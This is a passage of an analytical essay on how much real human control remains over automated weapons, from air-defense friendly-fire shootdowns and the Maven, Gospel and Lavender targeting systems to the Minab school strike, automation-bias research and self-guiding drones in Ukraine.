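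Some of the case studies fit the argument better than others. In 2014 a Buk missile launcher shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine, killing 298 people. The launcher was probably operating without the separate radar and command vehicles that normally support it, and no one has established whether it was in an automatic mode. In January 2020 an operator in an Iranian Tor missile crew fired on Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 near Tehran and shot it down, killing 176 people. According to an Iranian commander, the crew had been warned of cruise missiles, could not reach its superiors for permission, and had about ten seconds to decide. Of the five shootdowns, only that of the F-18 in 2003 clearly involved a machine launching a weapon without anyone intending it.

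This does not refute Bode and Watts, who are concerned with the quality of human control as well as who fired the weapon. Ten seconds is very little time to identify an airliner. But the Tor and Buk crews also lacked a picture of civilian air traffic, and someone firing by hand from the same vehicle would have lacked it too. Better information might have saved both airliners without any change to the weapons' automation.

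The main objection to their argument comes from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, even though it wants a treaty against fully autonomous weapons. In 2020 the campaign explained why Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, seemed acceptable. They work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, they target munitions and not people, and a person can override them. This distinction is reasonable, because a gun that protects one ship from incoming missiles has far fewer chances to kill the wrong person than a weapon that searches a city for soldiers.

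The distinction is more convincing for Phalanx than for Patriot or Aegis, which defend much larger areas and are meant to shoot at aircraft with people in them. The Tornado's crew died because a machine classified their aircraft as a munition, so a rule that allows automatic fire only at munitions depends on the machine's ability to recognize them. Having six seconds to override the machine may not give an operator much control. The campaign's position also lends some support to Bode and Watts's mechanism. If even the leading opponents of autonomous weapons accept a supervised automatic gun, decades of use may well have helped make it seem normal, though these opponents may simply have judged it correctly.

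The choice of cases is a more serious problem. Bode and Watts studied shootdowns because investigators and journalists had published details about the operators, which they rarely do for routine engagements. Their study has no count of how often supervised weapons fired correctly or how often an operator prevented a mistake. By 2017 the manufacturer had produced more than 850 Phalanx guns, and none of the five shootdowns involved one. A fuller sample would also include the *Stark*, whose crew had plenty of time, used its judgment and lost 37 people by not firing.

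A claim that control has declined also needs an earlier period for comparison. SAGE cannot provide one, because it never fired at a real enemy. Gunners who aimed by hand also shot down friendly aircraft. On one night in July 1943, Allied gunners on and off Sicily shot down 23 American transport planes that were bringing in American paratroopers, six of them before the troops could jump. Misidentification predates automation, though automation may have changed how the mistakes happen and left less time to catch them.

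Patriot's history both supports and contradicts the proposed mechanism. Between 1984 and 2003, the Army went from advising against the automatic mode to relying on it, largely because it seemed to work in 1991. This is the kind of drift that Bode and Watts describe. After the shootdowns, however, the Air Force moved firing authority back to people higher in the chain of command, who took longer to reach, and kept it there for at least 14 years. This suggests that a visible failure can raise a standard that precedent has lowered.

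### Friendly fire since 2024

On December 22, 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first destroyed one jet after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another. The ship's crew had mistaken the jets for antiship cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, the Yemeni group that had been attacking ships in the area.

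As on the *Vincennes*, the captain ordered the attack, but much of the *Gettysburg*'s equipment was faulty. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the data link that shares the positions of friendly aircraft and the system that identifies them by transponder both failed repeatedly. The crew on watch did not know that the identification system was not working. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and a radar plane overhead was having problems of its own. Several sources of information that should have been checks on one another were therefore poor at the same time.

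People missed chances to stop the attack. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. The *Gettysburg* had spent only 7 of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group and had not taken part in planning that day's strikes.

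Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that investigators found the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information he had, and that the crew had relied too heavily on the ship's technology. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence should raise doubt. Researchers have also studied it in experiments. The *Gettysburg*'s crew trusted equipment that had been failing for weeks, whereas the *Vincennes*'s crew had overlooked a correct display.

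The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shootdown to too little joint training, a crew that did not speak up forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the group. Bode and Watts had complained in 2021 that officials tend to blame such shootdowns on human error instead of examining the system, and this summary is a good example because it leaves out the equipment. The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 and started 15 training initiatives, but it also spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an identification problem that affected other ships.

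Less can be learned so far from the shootdowns of 2026. In March, early in the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15Es. On December 4 an American aircraft shot down an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the F-16 investigation is still open and gives no cause for the Kuwaiti mistake. Neither incident can yet be counted as a failure of automation.

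### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would raise the same problem on a much larger scale. The plans include interceptors in orbit that would attack a missile while its engines are still burning, which lasts roughly three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile. In that time, sensors have to detect the launch, computers have to predict the missile's path, and an interceptor has to reach it, so a person approving each shot might have well under a minute to decide.

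Because of this shortage of time, former Pentagon official Lisa Porter wants the shield's command system to make decisions without human input. Her recommendation is not the Pentagon's plan, and it may conflict with American law. In 1987 Congress barred federal agencies from developing command systems that would let a defense fire at ballistic missiles in this early phase "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Hawley quotes this provision as the origin of the requirement for positive human control.

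The wording does not specify whether someone has to approve each interception or can approve a whole battle at once, as Safeguard's operators did. It also does not specify how far in advance the decision can be made. Eisenhower's advance authorization for nuclear air defense, for example, was an affirmative human decision by the highest authority, made years before any bomber might have appeared. In the form Hawley quotes, the provision covers only the first minutes of a missile's flight, so it does not apply to interceptors that attack later.

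Other missile defenses already give people a smaller role. The designers of India's system told reporters in 2012 that it might need a person only to abort an interception. Letting a system fire without an order is easier to justify against ballistic missiles than against aircraft, because no airliner flies like a ballistic missile. But the false track that led to the F-18's destruction in 2003 also looked like a ballistic missile. Interceptors in orbit might make a comparable mistake by attacking a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew, and a supervisor would have at most a minute or two to recognize the error.

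## 2017 to 2026: software that proposes targets and people who approve them

Since 2017, armies have also adopted software that searches for buildings, vehicles and people to attack on the ground, whereas air defense weapons react to something flying toward them. In target nomination, the software proposes a target and a person approves or rejects it. The software therefore does part of the work that SAGE left to officers. SAGE's computer steered interceptors toward aircraft that people had identified and chosen, while targeting software helps to identify and choose the targets, and the person's part may shrink to approval. Yet by the usual labels it looks safer than a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, because it fires nothing itself and a human stays in the loop.

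Targeting software also sorts data in the opposite direction from SAGE. SAGE's computer mostly cleared aircraft and left officers to decide what the rest were. Targeting software picks a few possible targets out of a mass of images and messages, almost all of them about harmless things. Reviewers see those few items already labeled, and rarely see what the software passed over.

Time pressure also has a different cause. SAGE's operators had to act before the bomber reached its target. Officers may likewise have to act before a mobile missile launcher drives away, but a building stays where it is, so an officer with doubts can usually wait a day. If the people reviewing these targets are short of time, it is mostly because their commanders want to strike many buildings quickly.

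### From a satellite image to a strike order

CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how the main American system works, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe an Israeli one that rates people. Put together, the sequence looks roughly like this:

1. **Collect.** Satellites, drones, radars and intercepted messages supply the data. The version of Maven used in the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024.
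2. **Detect or score.** An image-recognition model finds a vehicle in a satellite picture and draws a yellow box around it. A system that rates people instead calculates a risk score from such things as phone records, social media connections and frequent changes of address.
3. **Rank.** The software puts the most likely or most important targets at the top of a list.
4. **Review.** An analyst confirms or rejects the label and compares it with other evidence.
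5. **Check the law.** A commander, usually advised by a military lawyer, has to judge whether the target is military and whether the attack would do excessive harm to civilians.
6. **Choose a weapon.** The software compares the available aircraft and missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike.
7. **Order the strike.** Someone gives the order, in Maven's case from the same screen, and then watches the result.

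Choosing a weapon is close to what SAGE's computer already did when it calculated which interceptors could reach a bomber. Detecting, scoring and ranking are new. Wood and colleagues argue that these functions let people hand over to software the morally weighty task of deciding who might die. Even if a person makes the whole decision, the way the software presents its recommendation can predispose them to accept it.

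Human review matters because a model that is right about most vehicles can still suggest mostly wrong targets. Suppose an area contains 10,000 vehicles, 100 of which are missile launchers, and a model finds 90 percent of the launchers and wrongly flags 2 percent of the other vehicles. It will flag 90 launchers and 198 harmless vehicles, so more than two-thirds of its suggestions are wrong. Raising the score a vehicle needs to be flagged removes many of the false alarms but also makes the model miss more launchers. A person sets that threshold before any particular target appears, and in doing so makes a decision about whom to attack.

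### Maven's growth

Project Maven began in 2017, when American drones were filming more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took its place. The project's best-known product is Maven Smart System, which combines many sources of intelligence on one map and lets users find targets and order strikes. It had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. CSIS estimates that it has since grown to roughly 80,000, based on Palantir's claim that the number of users doubles every six months. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026), every regional command was using the system in March 2026, when the deputy defense secretary ordered permanent funding for it.

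The clearest evidence of how much labor the software saves comes from a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the software to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that many regard as the most efficient in American history. The corps needed about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the older cell.

If each of these cells had to handle 1,000 targets a day, with everyone working around the clock, the larger one would have 48 hours of staff time for each target and the smaller one about 29 minutes. Much of the lost time may have been drudgery. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analyzing it. But 3 percent of 48 hours is about 86 minutes, three times the smaller cell's total time per target. The workload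 is invented, so the exact ratio means little. But the example shows that a staff can shrink so much that people have less time to think about each target, even if the software does all the drudgery.

Figures for speed and staffing also don't measure accuracy. CSIS writes that the system can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but supports this with figures for productivity, not errors. But Air Force Times cites 2024 data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. The software has improved since then, and analysts are supposed to check its labels, so 60 percent is not the accuracy of the strikes. At that rate, though, a reviewer who approved every label would have been much less accurate than an analyst working without the software.

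### Iran, February 2026

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on February 28, 2026. In the first 24 hours, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before. That averages about one target every 86 seconds. Because many people work at once and militaries prepare target lists years ahead, this average does not show how long anyone had to review a target.

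Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that officials described Maven as a tool for identifying the most important targets and helping to choose weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the American forces, confirmed in a video statement carried by Newswav that they were using AI to sift data and said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot".

On the first morning, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports at least 165 civilian deaths, while Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults killed. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It was once inside the base's perimeter, but a wall went up between them sometime between 2013 and 2016. By 2026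 the school had its own website.

American investigators soon concluded that the United States was responsible and that old intelligence was a likely cause. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarizes reporting by the Los Angeles Times, explains how the mistake went uncorrected for so long. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital tool, but the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, relying on images that were seven years old. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late.

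People also had chances to catch the mistake in the weeks before the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that senior officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence. American doctrine includes an optional step, called target vetting, to check the intelligence behind a target, but it is unclear whether anyone carried it out. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance. Reviewers who did not compare new images with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the site was military.

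The official account is incomplete. Investigators gave their findings to Central Command in April, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. In July the Associated Press (2026) wrote that the administration had not published the findings or directly accepted blame.

Nobody has established that AI picked out the school. More than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March whether it had. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that human error was more likely. The officials had some incentive to say so, because the Pentagon was expanding Maven that same month. But the unread note of 2019 and the seven-year-old images support their explanation, since both problems would have existed without AI.

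Accounts of what the AI did elsewhere in the campaign also conflict. The Decoder writes that Claude, Anthropic's language model, which is built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times says that Claude works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest for intelligence officers, and does not directly create targets. The Times's account fits better with how the system works. Image-recognition models and existing databases supply most of the possible targets, and a language model helps users search them, find patterns and draft plans. The figure of 1,000 is also suspiciously close to the number of targets struck with help from Maven as a whole.

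*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) compares Minab with two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. The comparison is fair because American forces were hitting the wrong people long before Maven had tens of thousands of users.

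Striking a target on outdated intelligence is an old error, but faster targeting can make it more frequent. Suppose that one in every thousand entries on a target list is badly out of date. A force that strikes 100 targets a day will hit one of these every ten days on average, and a force that strikes 1,000 will hit one every day, unless it also does ten times as much checking. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a profession and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. A shortage of specialists gives an army a strong reason to buy targeting software, but it also leaves the army less able to check the results.

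### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's software raises the question of control more directly than Maven does, because some of it reportedly rated individual people. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, using drone footage, intercepted communications and data on people's movements. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that intelligence staff used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system had produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021. Wood and colleagues report that Israel has also played Gospel down, likening it to a glorified Excel sheet, and says that a person must always approve an attack.

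Lavender is a database that scores people by how likely they are to be militants and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Most of what outsiders know about its use comes from the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham, who interviewed six intelligence officers for *+972 Magazine* in April 2024. They said that Lavender had flagged as many as 37,000 Palestinians in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorizing a strike. The military had manually checked a sample of several hundred names and found Lavender right about 90 percent of the time.

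If the rate in the sample held for the full list, about 3,700 of the people on it had no real connection to a militant group. The military did not attack everyone on the list, so this is not an estimate of deaths. According to Abraham's sources, officers used their 20 seconds mainly to confirm that the target was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their ranks. That check would catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a male police officer or aid worker whose pattern of phone calls resembled a militant's, or a man who had been given a militant's old phone.

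Commanders had also loosened the limits on civilian deaths. Abraham's sources said that officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on one junior militant. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order from the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. Commanders, rather than the software, decided how many bystanders an attack could kill and how high a score was enough to mark someone. Both decisions would have led to civilian deaths even if every name on the list had been correct.

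The Israeli military denied the central claim. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one, that Lavender was only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. Part of this disagreement is about words, because software that combines sources and ranks people by the result can fairly be called either a database or an AI system. The more important disagreement is about how carefully analysts examined each name, and the military has published no records that would settle it.

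Little evidence has come out since then to settle the question. Wood and colleagues, writing in February 2026, still trace most of the public information to interviews with Israeli intelligence staff. In August 2025, *+972 Magazine* and *The Guardian* reported on a classified Israeli database. As of that May, it listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead, while Gaza's health ministry counted about 53,000 deaths. The Israeli military disputed the figures, which suggest that most of the dead were civilians. The figures do not show how many people died because Lavender had misidentified someone, since the total also includes bystanders and people killed in other attacks.

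### What happens when people get advice from a machine

On September 16, 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives that holds hearings but cannot pass laws, held a hearing on military AI. By then members of Congress had introduced several bills on it. The witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university, and none represented the Pentagon. The commission's page for the hearing, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, lists Abraham's article among the documents submitted for the record. The witnesses' main point, according to Oliverio's *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), was that a person's approval may not be enough, because the software leaves less time to intervene. Lenta.ru's Russian-language summary, *Конгрессу США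 рассказали об опасном аспекте развития ИИ* (2026), says her article concluded that the growing problem is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

Whether human approval is an effective check depends partly on how people treat a machine's advice. The largest study of this on a military task is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024) by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or to an adversary. They then saw a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer.

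Participants' trust in AI varied with how much they knew about it. Those who knew least were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most likely to defer to it when they should not have, and the effect leveled off among those who knew most. People also relied more on advice when the task was hard, and when the researchers described the adviser, human or machine, as highly competent. A short military course on a new system might therefore move its operators from distrust to overconfidence. But the participants were ordinary adults with nothing at stake, and soldiers who work with the same software every day may behave differently.

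Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested something closer to a decision to kill in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants briefly saw images of people marked as enemies or civilians, then had to say from memory which was which and decide whether to fire a missile. A robot commented on each answer. Its advice was random, and the researchers had told participants that it could be wrong. When the robot disagreed, participants changed their answers in the majority of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent. The advice was hard to resist because participants could not look at the images again, whereas a targeting officer can if there is time.

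Professional training does not remove the problem. In a 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed written cases with advice from a language model. All of them had taken a course on using AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. The researchers planted errors in the advice given to half of the doctors, on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored about 73 percent, and the doctors with correct advice scored about 85 percent. The sample is small and diagnosis is not targeting, but the doctors were trained, worked in their own field, and could reread each case as often as they liked.

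Other experts trust software too little. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, reports an experiment in which radiologists received an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays. On average the predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight relative to their own readings. Such distrust can also kill people, for example if an officer ignores a correct warning that a building is a school. An army that trains its reviewers only to be suspicious could therefore replace one kind of error with the other. Reviewers need to know in which situations the software tends to be wrong, and Patriot's operators lacked much the same knowledge in 2003.

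### VioGén: counting the overrides

Armies do not publish how often their officers reject targets that software proposes. A rare count from another field comes from VioGén, a system Spanish police have used since 2007 to estimate how likely a victim of domestic violence is to be attacked again. An officer fills in a questionnaire about the case, and the software calculates a level of risk, which determines how much protection the police provide. Officers who think the risk is greater can raise the level.

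A 2022 external audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish group that examines algorithms, reported that officers kept the software's level in 95 percent of cases. That figure alone cannot show that the police had stopped thinking for themselves, though it is often quoted as proof. If the software were right 95 percent of the time, ideal officers would accept its answer just as often. Measuring automation bias would require knowing how often officers overrode the software's level when it was wrong.

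In 2024 The New York Times described a judicial review of 98 killings of women whose risk VioGén had assessed. The software had rated 55 of the women as facing negligible or low risk, and officers had either accepted those ratings or not raised them enough. About 83 percent of all active cases had one of these two ratings, but those cases accounted for only 56 percent of the deaths. If the two sets of figures are comparable, a woman with one of these ratings was about a quarter as likely to be killed as a woman with a higher one. The score was therefore informative, but it was still dangerous to treat a low rating as a sign that a woman was safe.

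Spain introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025. It dropped the lowest of the old risk levels, so every woman who reports abuse now counts as facing at least some risk. The change works even if officers become no more skeptical of the software's answer, which they will probably keep accepting most of the time.

VioGén is a more favorable case than military targeting in one respect. When it underestimates a victim's risk, she may return to the police, who can reassess her. People whom targeting software wrongly marks do not know they have been marked, so they cannot object.

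### The case for the software

Supporters of targeting software argue mainly that nobody can do the work without it. In 2022 an executive of the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to examine the images its satellites took in a single day. Without software, nobody would see most of those images, including any showing a new playground beside a naval base. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Central Command, told Task & Purpose that he favors using AI in target selection for this reason. In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation calls for more oversight of such systems but accepts that there is a serious case for them, because they process information at a scale and speed that no team of people can match.

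This is a good argument that software can give an officer more information about each target. It does not show that officers use the information to make fewer mistakes, and there is hardly any public evidence that they do. Research on other tasks is mildly discouraging. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024) and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were better than the AI at the task, and to hurt when the AI was better. If the figures of 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for its analysts still held, the analysts would be better than the software, and their review would add something. As the software improves, it may overtake them, and an army will then find it harder to show that its reviewers help.

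David Deptula, a retired general who planned the air attacks of the 1991 Gulf War, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the sequence of an attack and AI that controls it. Formally, every system described here supports the sequence, since a person approves each strike. The officers in Abraham's account also approved each strike, but if that account is accurate, Lavender's score had in effect determined the outcome in most cases before they looked.

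The most promising proposal is to use software to check targets rather than propose them. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare the target database with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. This check would probably have caught the school in Minab, which appeared online under its own name. Like SAGE's computer when it compared tracks with flight plans, the software would look for evidence that something is harmless. A false alarm would do little harm, because it would take an analyst a few minutes to review and delay a strike by a day.

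## 2022 to 2026: drones that steer themselves to a target a person has chosen

Many attack drones now have terminal guidance, software that steers the last stretch of an attack. Much as with SAGE's data link, a person chooses the target and a machine steers toward it. But the pilot aboard an F-106 could break off the attack, whereas a drone's pilot relies on a radio link that the enemy is trying to cut.

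In Ukraine, most of these weapons are small first-person-view (FPV) drones. A pilot flies one by watching video from its camera, usually to crash it and the explosive it carries into a target. Jammers near the target drown out the radio signal, and hills and trees can block it as the drone descends. The pilot therefore tends to lose the video in the last seconds, when steering matters most.

### From lock-on to impact

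The pilot flies by hand until a target, such as a truck, appears in the video, and then marks it on the screen, which is called locking on. A small computer on the drone stores what the marked patch looks like, searches each new frame for the closest match, and steers toward it. Because the camera is also on board, the drone keeps steering toward the target after jamming has cut its link to the pilot.

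SAGE calculated on the ground how far ahead of a moving target to aim. Many guided missiles use a simpler rule called proportional navigation:

turn rate = *N* × (rate at which the direction to the target changes)

Engineers usually set *N* between 3 and 5. If the direction to the target stays constant while the distance shrinks, the missile will hit it, so the missile flies straight. If the direction drifts by one degree per second and *N* is 3, the missile turns by three degrees per second until the drift stops. The missile doesn't need to know the target's speed or position, so a camera and motion sensors are enough to apply the rule.

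Tracking software follows a patch of the image without identifying what it shows. If it is following a truck that passes behind a barn and a similar truck comes out, the software may follow the wrong one, much as SAGE's computer could confuse two crossing tracks. A separate function, recognition, uses a model trained on pictures of military equipment to label objects in the video, which helps the pilot find a target sooner.

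According to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, the range at which the software can recognize a target has grown from 300 meters to an average of about 1 kilometer in combat, and to 2 kilometers in the best conditions. A drone flying at 100 kilometers per hour covers 300 meters in 11 seconds and 1 kilometer in 36. The longer range lets the pilot lock on before the drone gets close to a jammer, but the pilot may last see the target more than half a minute before impact. The pilot can still override the software while the link works, but if the link is lost, nobody can call off the attack, even if an ambulance pulls up beside the target.

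### Hit rates

CSIS estimates that ordinary drone attacks succeed 10 to 20 percent of the time, and that drones that steer themselves succeed 70 to 80 percent of the time. If each attempt is independent, a crew needs 19 drones for a 95 percent chance of at least one hit when its success rate is 15 percent, and three when the rate is 75 percent. CSIS's own estimate is that one or two drones can now do what used to take eight or nine.

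These figures are estimates, not the results of a controlled trial. They come from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have a reason to quote high numbers. A "hit" can also mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target. The study's claim that self-steering makes success three to four times as likely is true only for crews that already hit 20 percent of the time. For crews at 10 percent, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold. Even a threefold improvement is enough to explain why both armies want the software.

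Few drones had AI guidance at first. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Breaking Defense reported an estimate by Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, that the military's goal was to have AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025. In June 2026, *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) still described pilots flying by hand until the last stretch of the flight.

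Self-steering also makes pilots easier to train. Soldiers can learn to use the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day, according to CSIS. This helps an army that is short of people, but a pilot with a day's training will be less able to take over if the lock fails.

### Interceptor drones

Ukraine uses interceptor drones to defend against air attack, as SAGE was built to do, but on a smaller scale. The drones mainly target Shaheds, Iranian-designed long-range attack drones that Russia launches at Ukrainian cities. On June 8, 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defense minister, announced that Ukraine was increasing production of an interceptor that automates 95 percent of the process.

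*Українські дрони почали самостійно збивати "Шахеди"* (RBC-Ukraine, 2026) reports Fedorov's description of how the system works. The operator watches targets move in real time, picks one, and orders the attack. The system then flies the interceptor to the target, recognizes the Shahed, and homes in on it. The weapon had already passed a combat trial in the Kharkiv region.

The 5 percent left to the operator includes choosing the target and ordering the attack. A system can therefore be 95 percent automated and still leave people the decisions that SAGE's officers made.

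| Step | Attack drone with lock-on | Automated interceptor |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the target | The pilot, sometimes with recognition software | The system shows moving targets to the operator |
| Choosing it and ordering the attack | The pilot | The operator |
| Flying to the area | The pilot | The software |
| Recognizing the target up close | The pilot, before lock-on | The software |
| Steering the last stretch | The software | The software |

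The interceptor's software recognizes the Shahed after the operator has given the order, so, like Bomarc's seeker, it could lock onto a different aircraft from the one the operator picked. Hitting another drone by mistake would usually do little harm. The serious danger is hitting a friendly aircraft with a crew, like the two that Patriot shot down in 2003.

Most interceptors probably do less than this one. In August 2026, RBC-Ukraine reported that only some drones help with locking on to a target in the air and keeping the lock.

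The 95 percent is not a hit rate, and the available results cover Ukraine's air defense as a whole. Katola (2026), in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*, reports that a third of the jet-powered Shaheds evaded interception in October. The defenses therefore stopped about two-thirds of them, but that figure does not show how much automatic steering contributed.

### Speed for interceptors, jamming for attack drones

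Ukraine is automating its interceptors because of the speed and number of targets, the same reasons the Air Force automated air defense with SAGE. Fedorov said the technology allows a faster response to mass attacks. Russia's newer jet-powered Shaheds fly at up to 600 kilometers per hour, and *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving* (Altman, 2026) describes how one model uses speed and altitude to escape cheap interceptors. *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production* (Katola, 2026) reports that mobile teams shooting at the faster drones from the ground can have six seconds to react, down from about a minute. A drone flying at 600 kilometers per hour covers one kilometer in that time.

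Jamming is the main reason to automate attack drones. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* lists resistance to jamming first among the advantages of AI weapons. Jamming was also a minor reason for SAGE's data link, but when jamming or chaff defeated SAGE's computer, people took over the tracking by hand. In Ukraine, jamming cuts the operator off from the drone, and only the drone's software can keep steering it to the target.

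Jamming creates a pressure toward automatic choice of targets that SAGE did not have. Automatic steering solved much of SAGE's problem with speed and left the officers at their consoles time to decide. Lock-on solves the jamming problem only if the link lasts until the target is in view. If a jammer cuts the link five kilometers from the target, the pilot has nothing to lock on to. The drone can still fly to a place someone chose before launch, which is enough to hit a building, but to hit a truck that has moved, the drone has to find the truck without help.

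The Ukrainian research group Molfar argues in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* that to attack moving targets deep inside Ukraine, Russia needs either good communications, such as a satellite network or a chain of relays, or weapons that search an area by themselves. Russia lacks a satellite system like Starlink, so Molfar expects it to build weapons that search by themselves.

But an army can also respond to jamming by improving the link. Both sides use FPV drones that trail a fiber-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. Moroziuk (2026) reports in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that Russia has also put cameras and mesh networks on long-range drones that attack Kyiv. In a mesh network, drones relay signals to one another, so a person can keep steering from far away. Jamming therefore makes automatic choice more attractive without making it the only option.

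### Zaporizhzhia, July 6, 2026

The best-documented case of a drone choosing its own target is an attack that killed three civilians at a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

By their account, Russian operators programmed a drone called a Molniya to fly to the gas station. On the final approach, software trained to recognize propane tanks was supposed to pick the aiming point. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) adds that the drone never reached the tanks. It failed to get around a building and exploded nearby.

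The evidence for the account varies in strength. The drones had cameras but no antennas for an operator's signals, and the group of about six transmitted no radio signals. This suggests that nobody was steering them, though a drone that flies to stored coordinates needs none either. Investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer the size of a small circuit board that costs a few hundred dollars. It also held pictures of the terrain along the route, so the drone could have used it just to navigate.

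The strongest evidence is the code, which Ukrainian experts said was unencrypted and showed which kinds of objects the software was trained to recognize and attack. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attacks, but the article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. All the technical evidence came from the Ukrainian side, which has an interest in publicizing Russian attacks on civilians. The account is still credible, because Ukraine had found similar wreckage before July 6 and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that the computers were its products.

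Whether the drone "chose its target" depends on what counts as the target. People chose the gas station, a civilian site, and left the software to choose a tank within it. The deaths also seem to have happened because the steering failed, not because the software mistook one object for another. An operator flying the same drone by hand might have avoided the building, but the decision to attack a gas station would have been no better.

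Software that adds little risk when a drone searches near a carefully chosen point can be very dangerous when the drone may search a much larger area. Suppose a city has five objects per square kilometer that the software would mistake for a propane tank. A drone that searches within 100 meters of a chosen point covers about 0.03 square kilometers and will usually find none of them. A drone that searches within two kilometers covers 400 times the area, which would contain about 63 of them.

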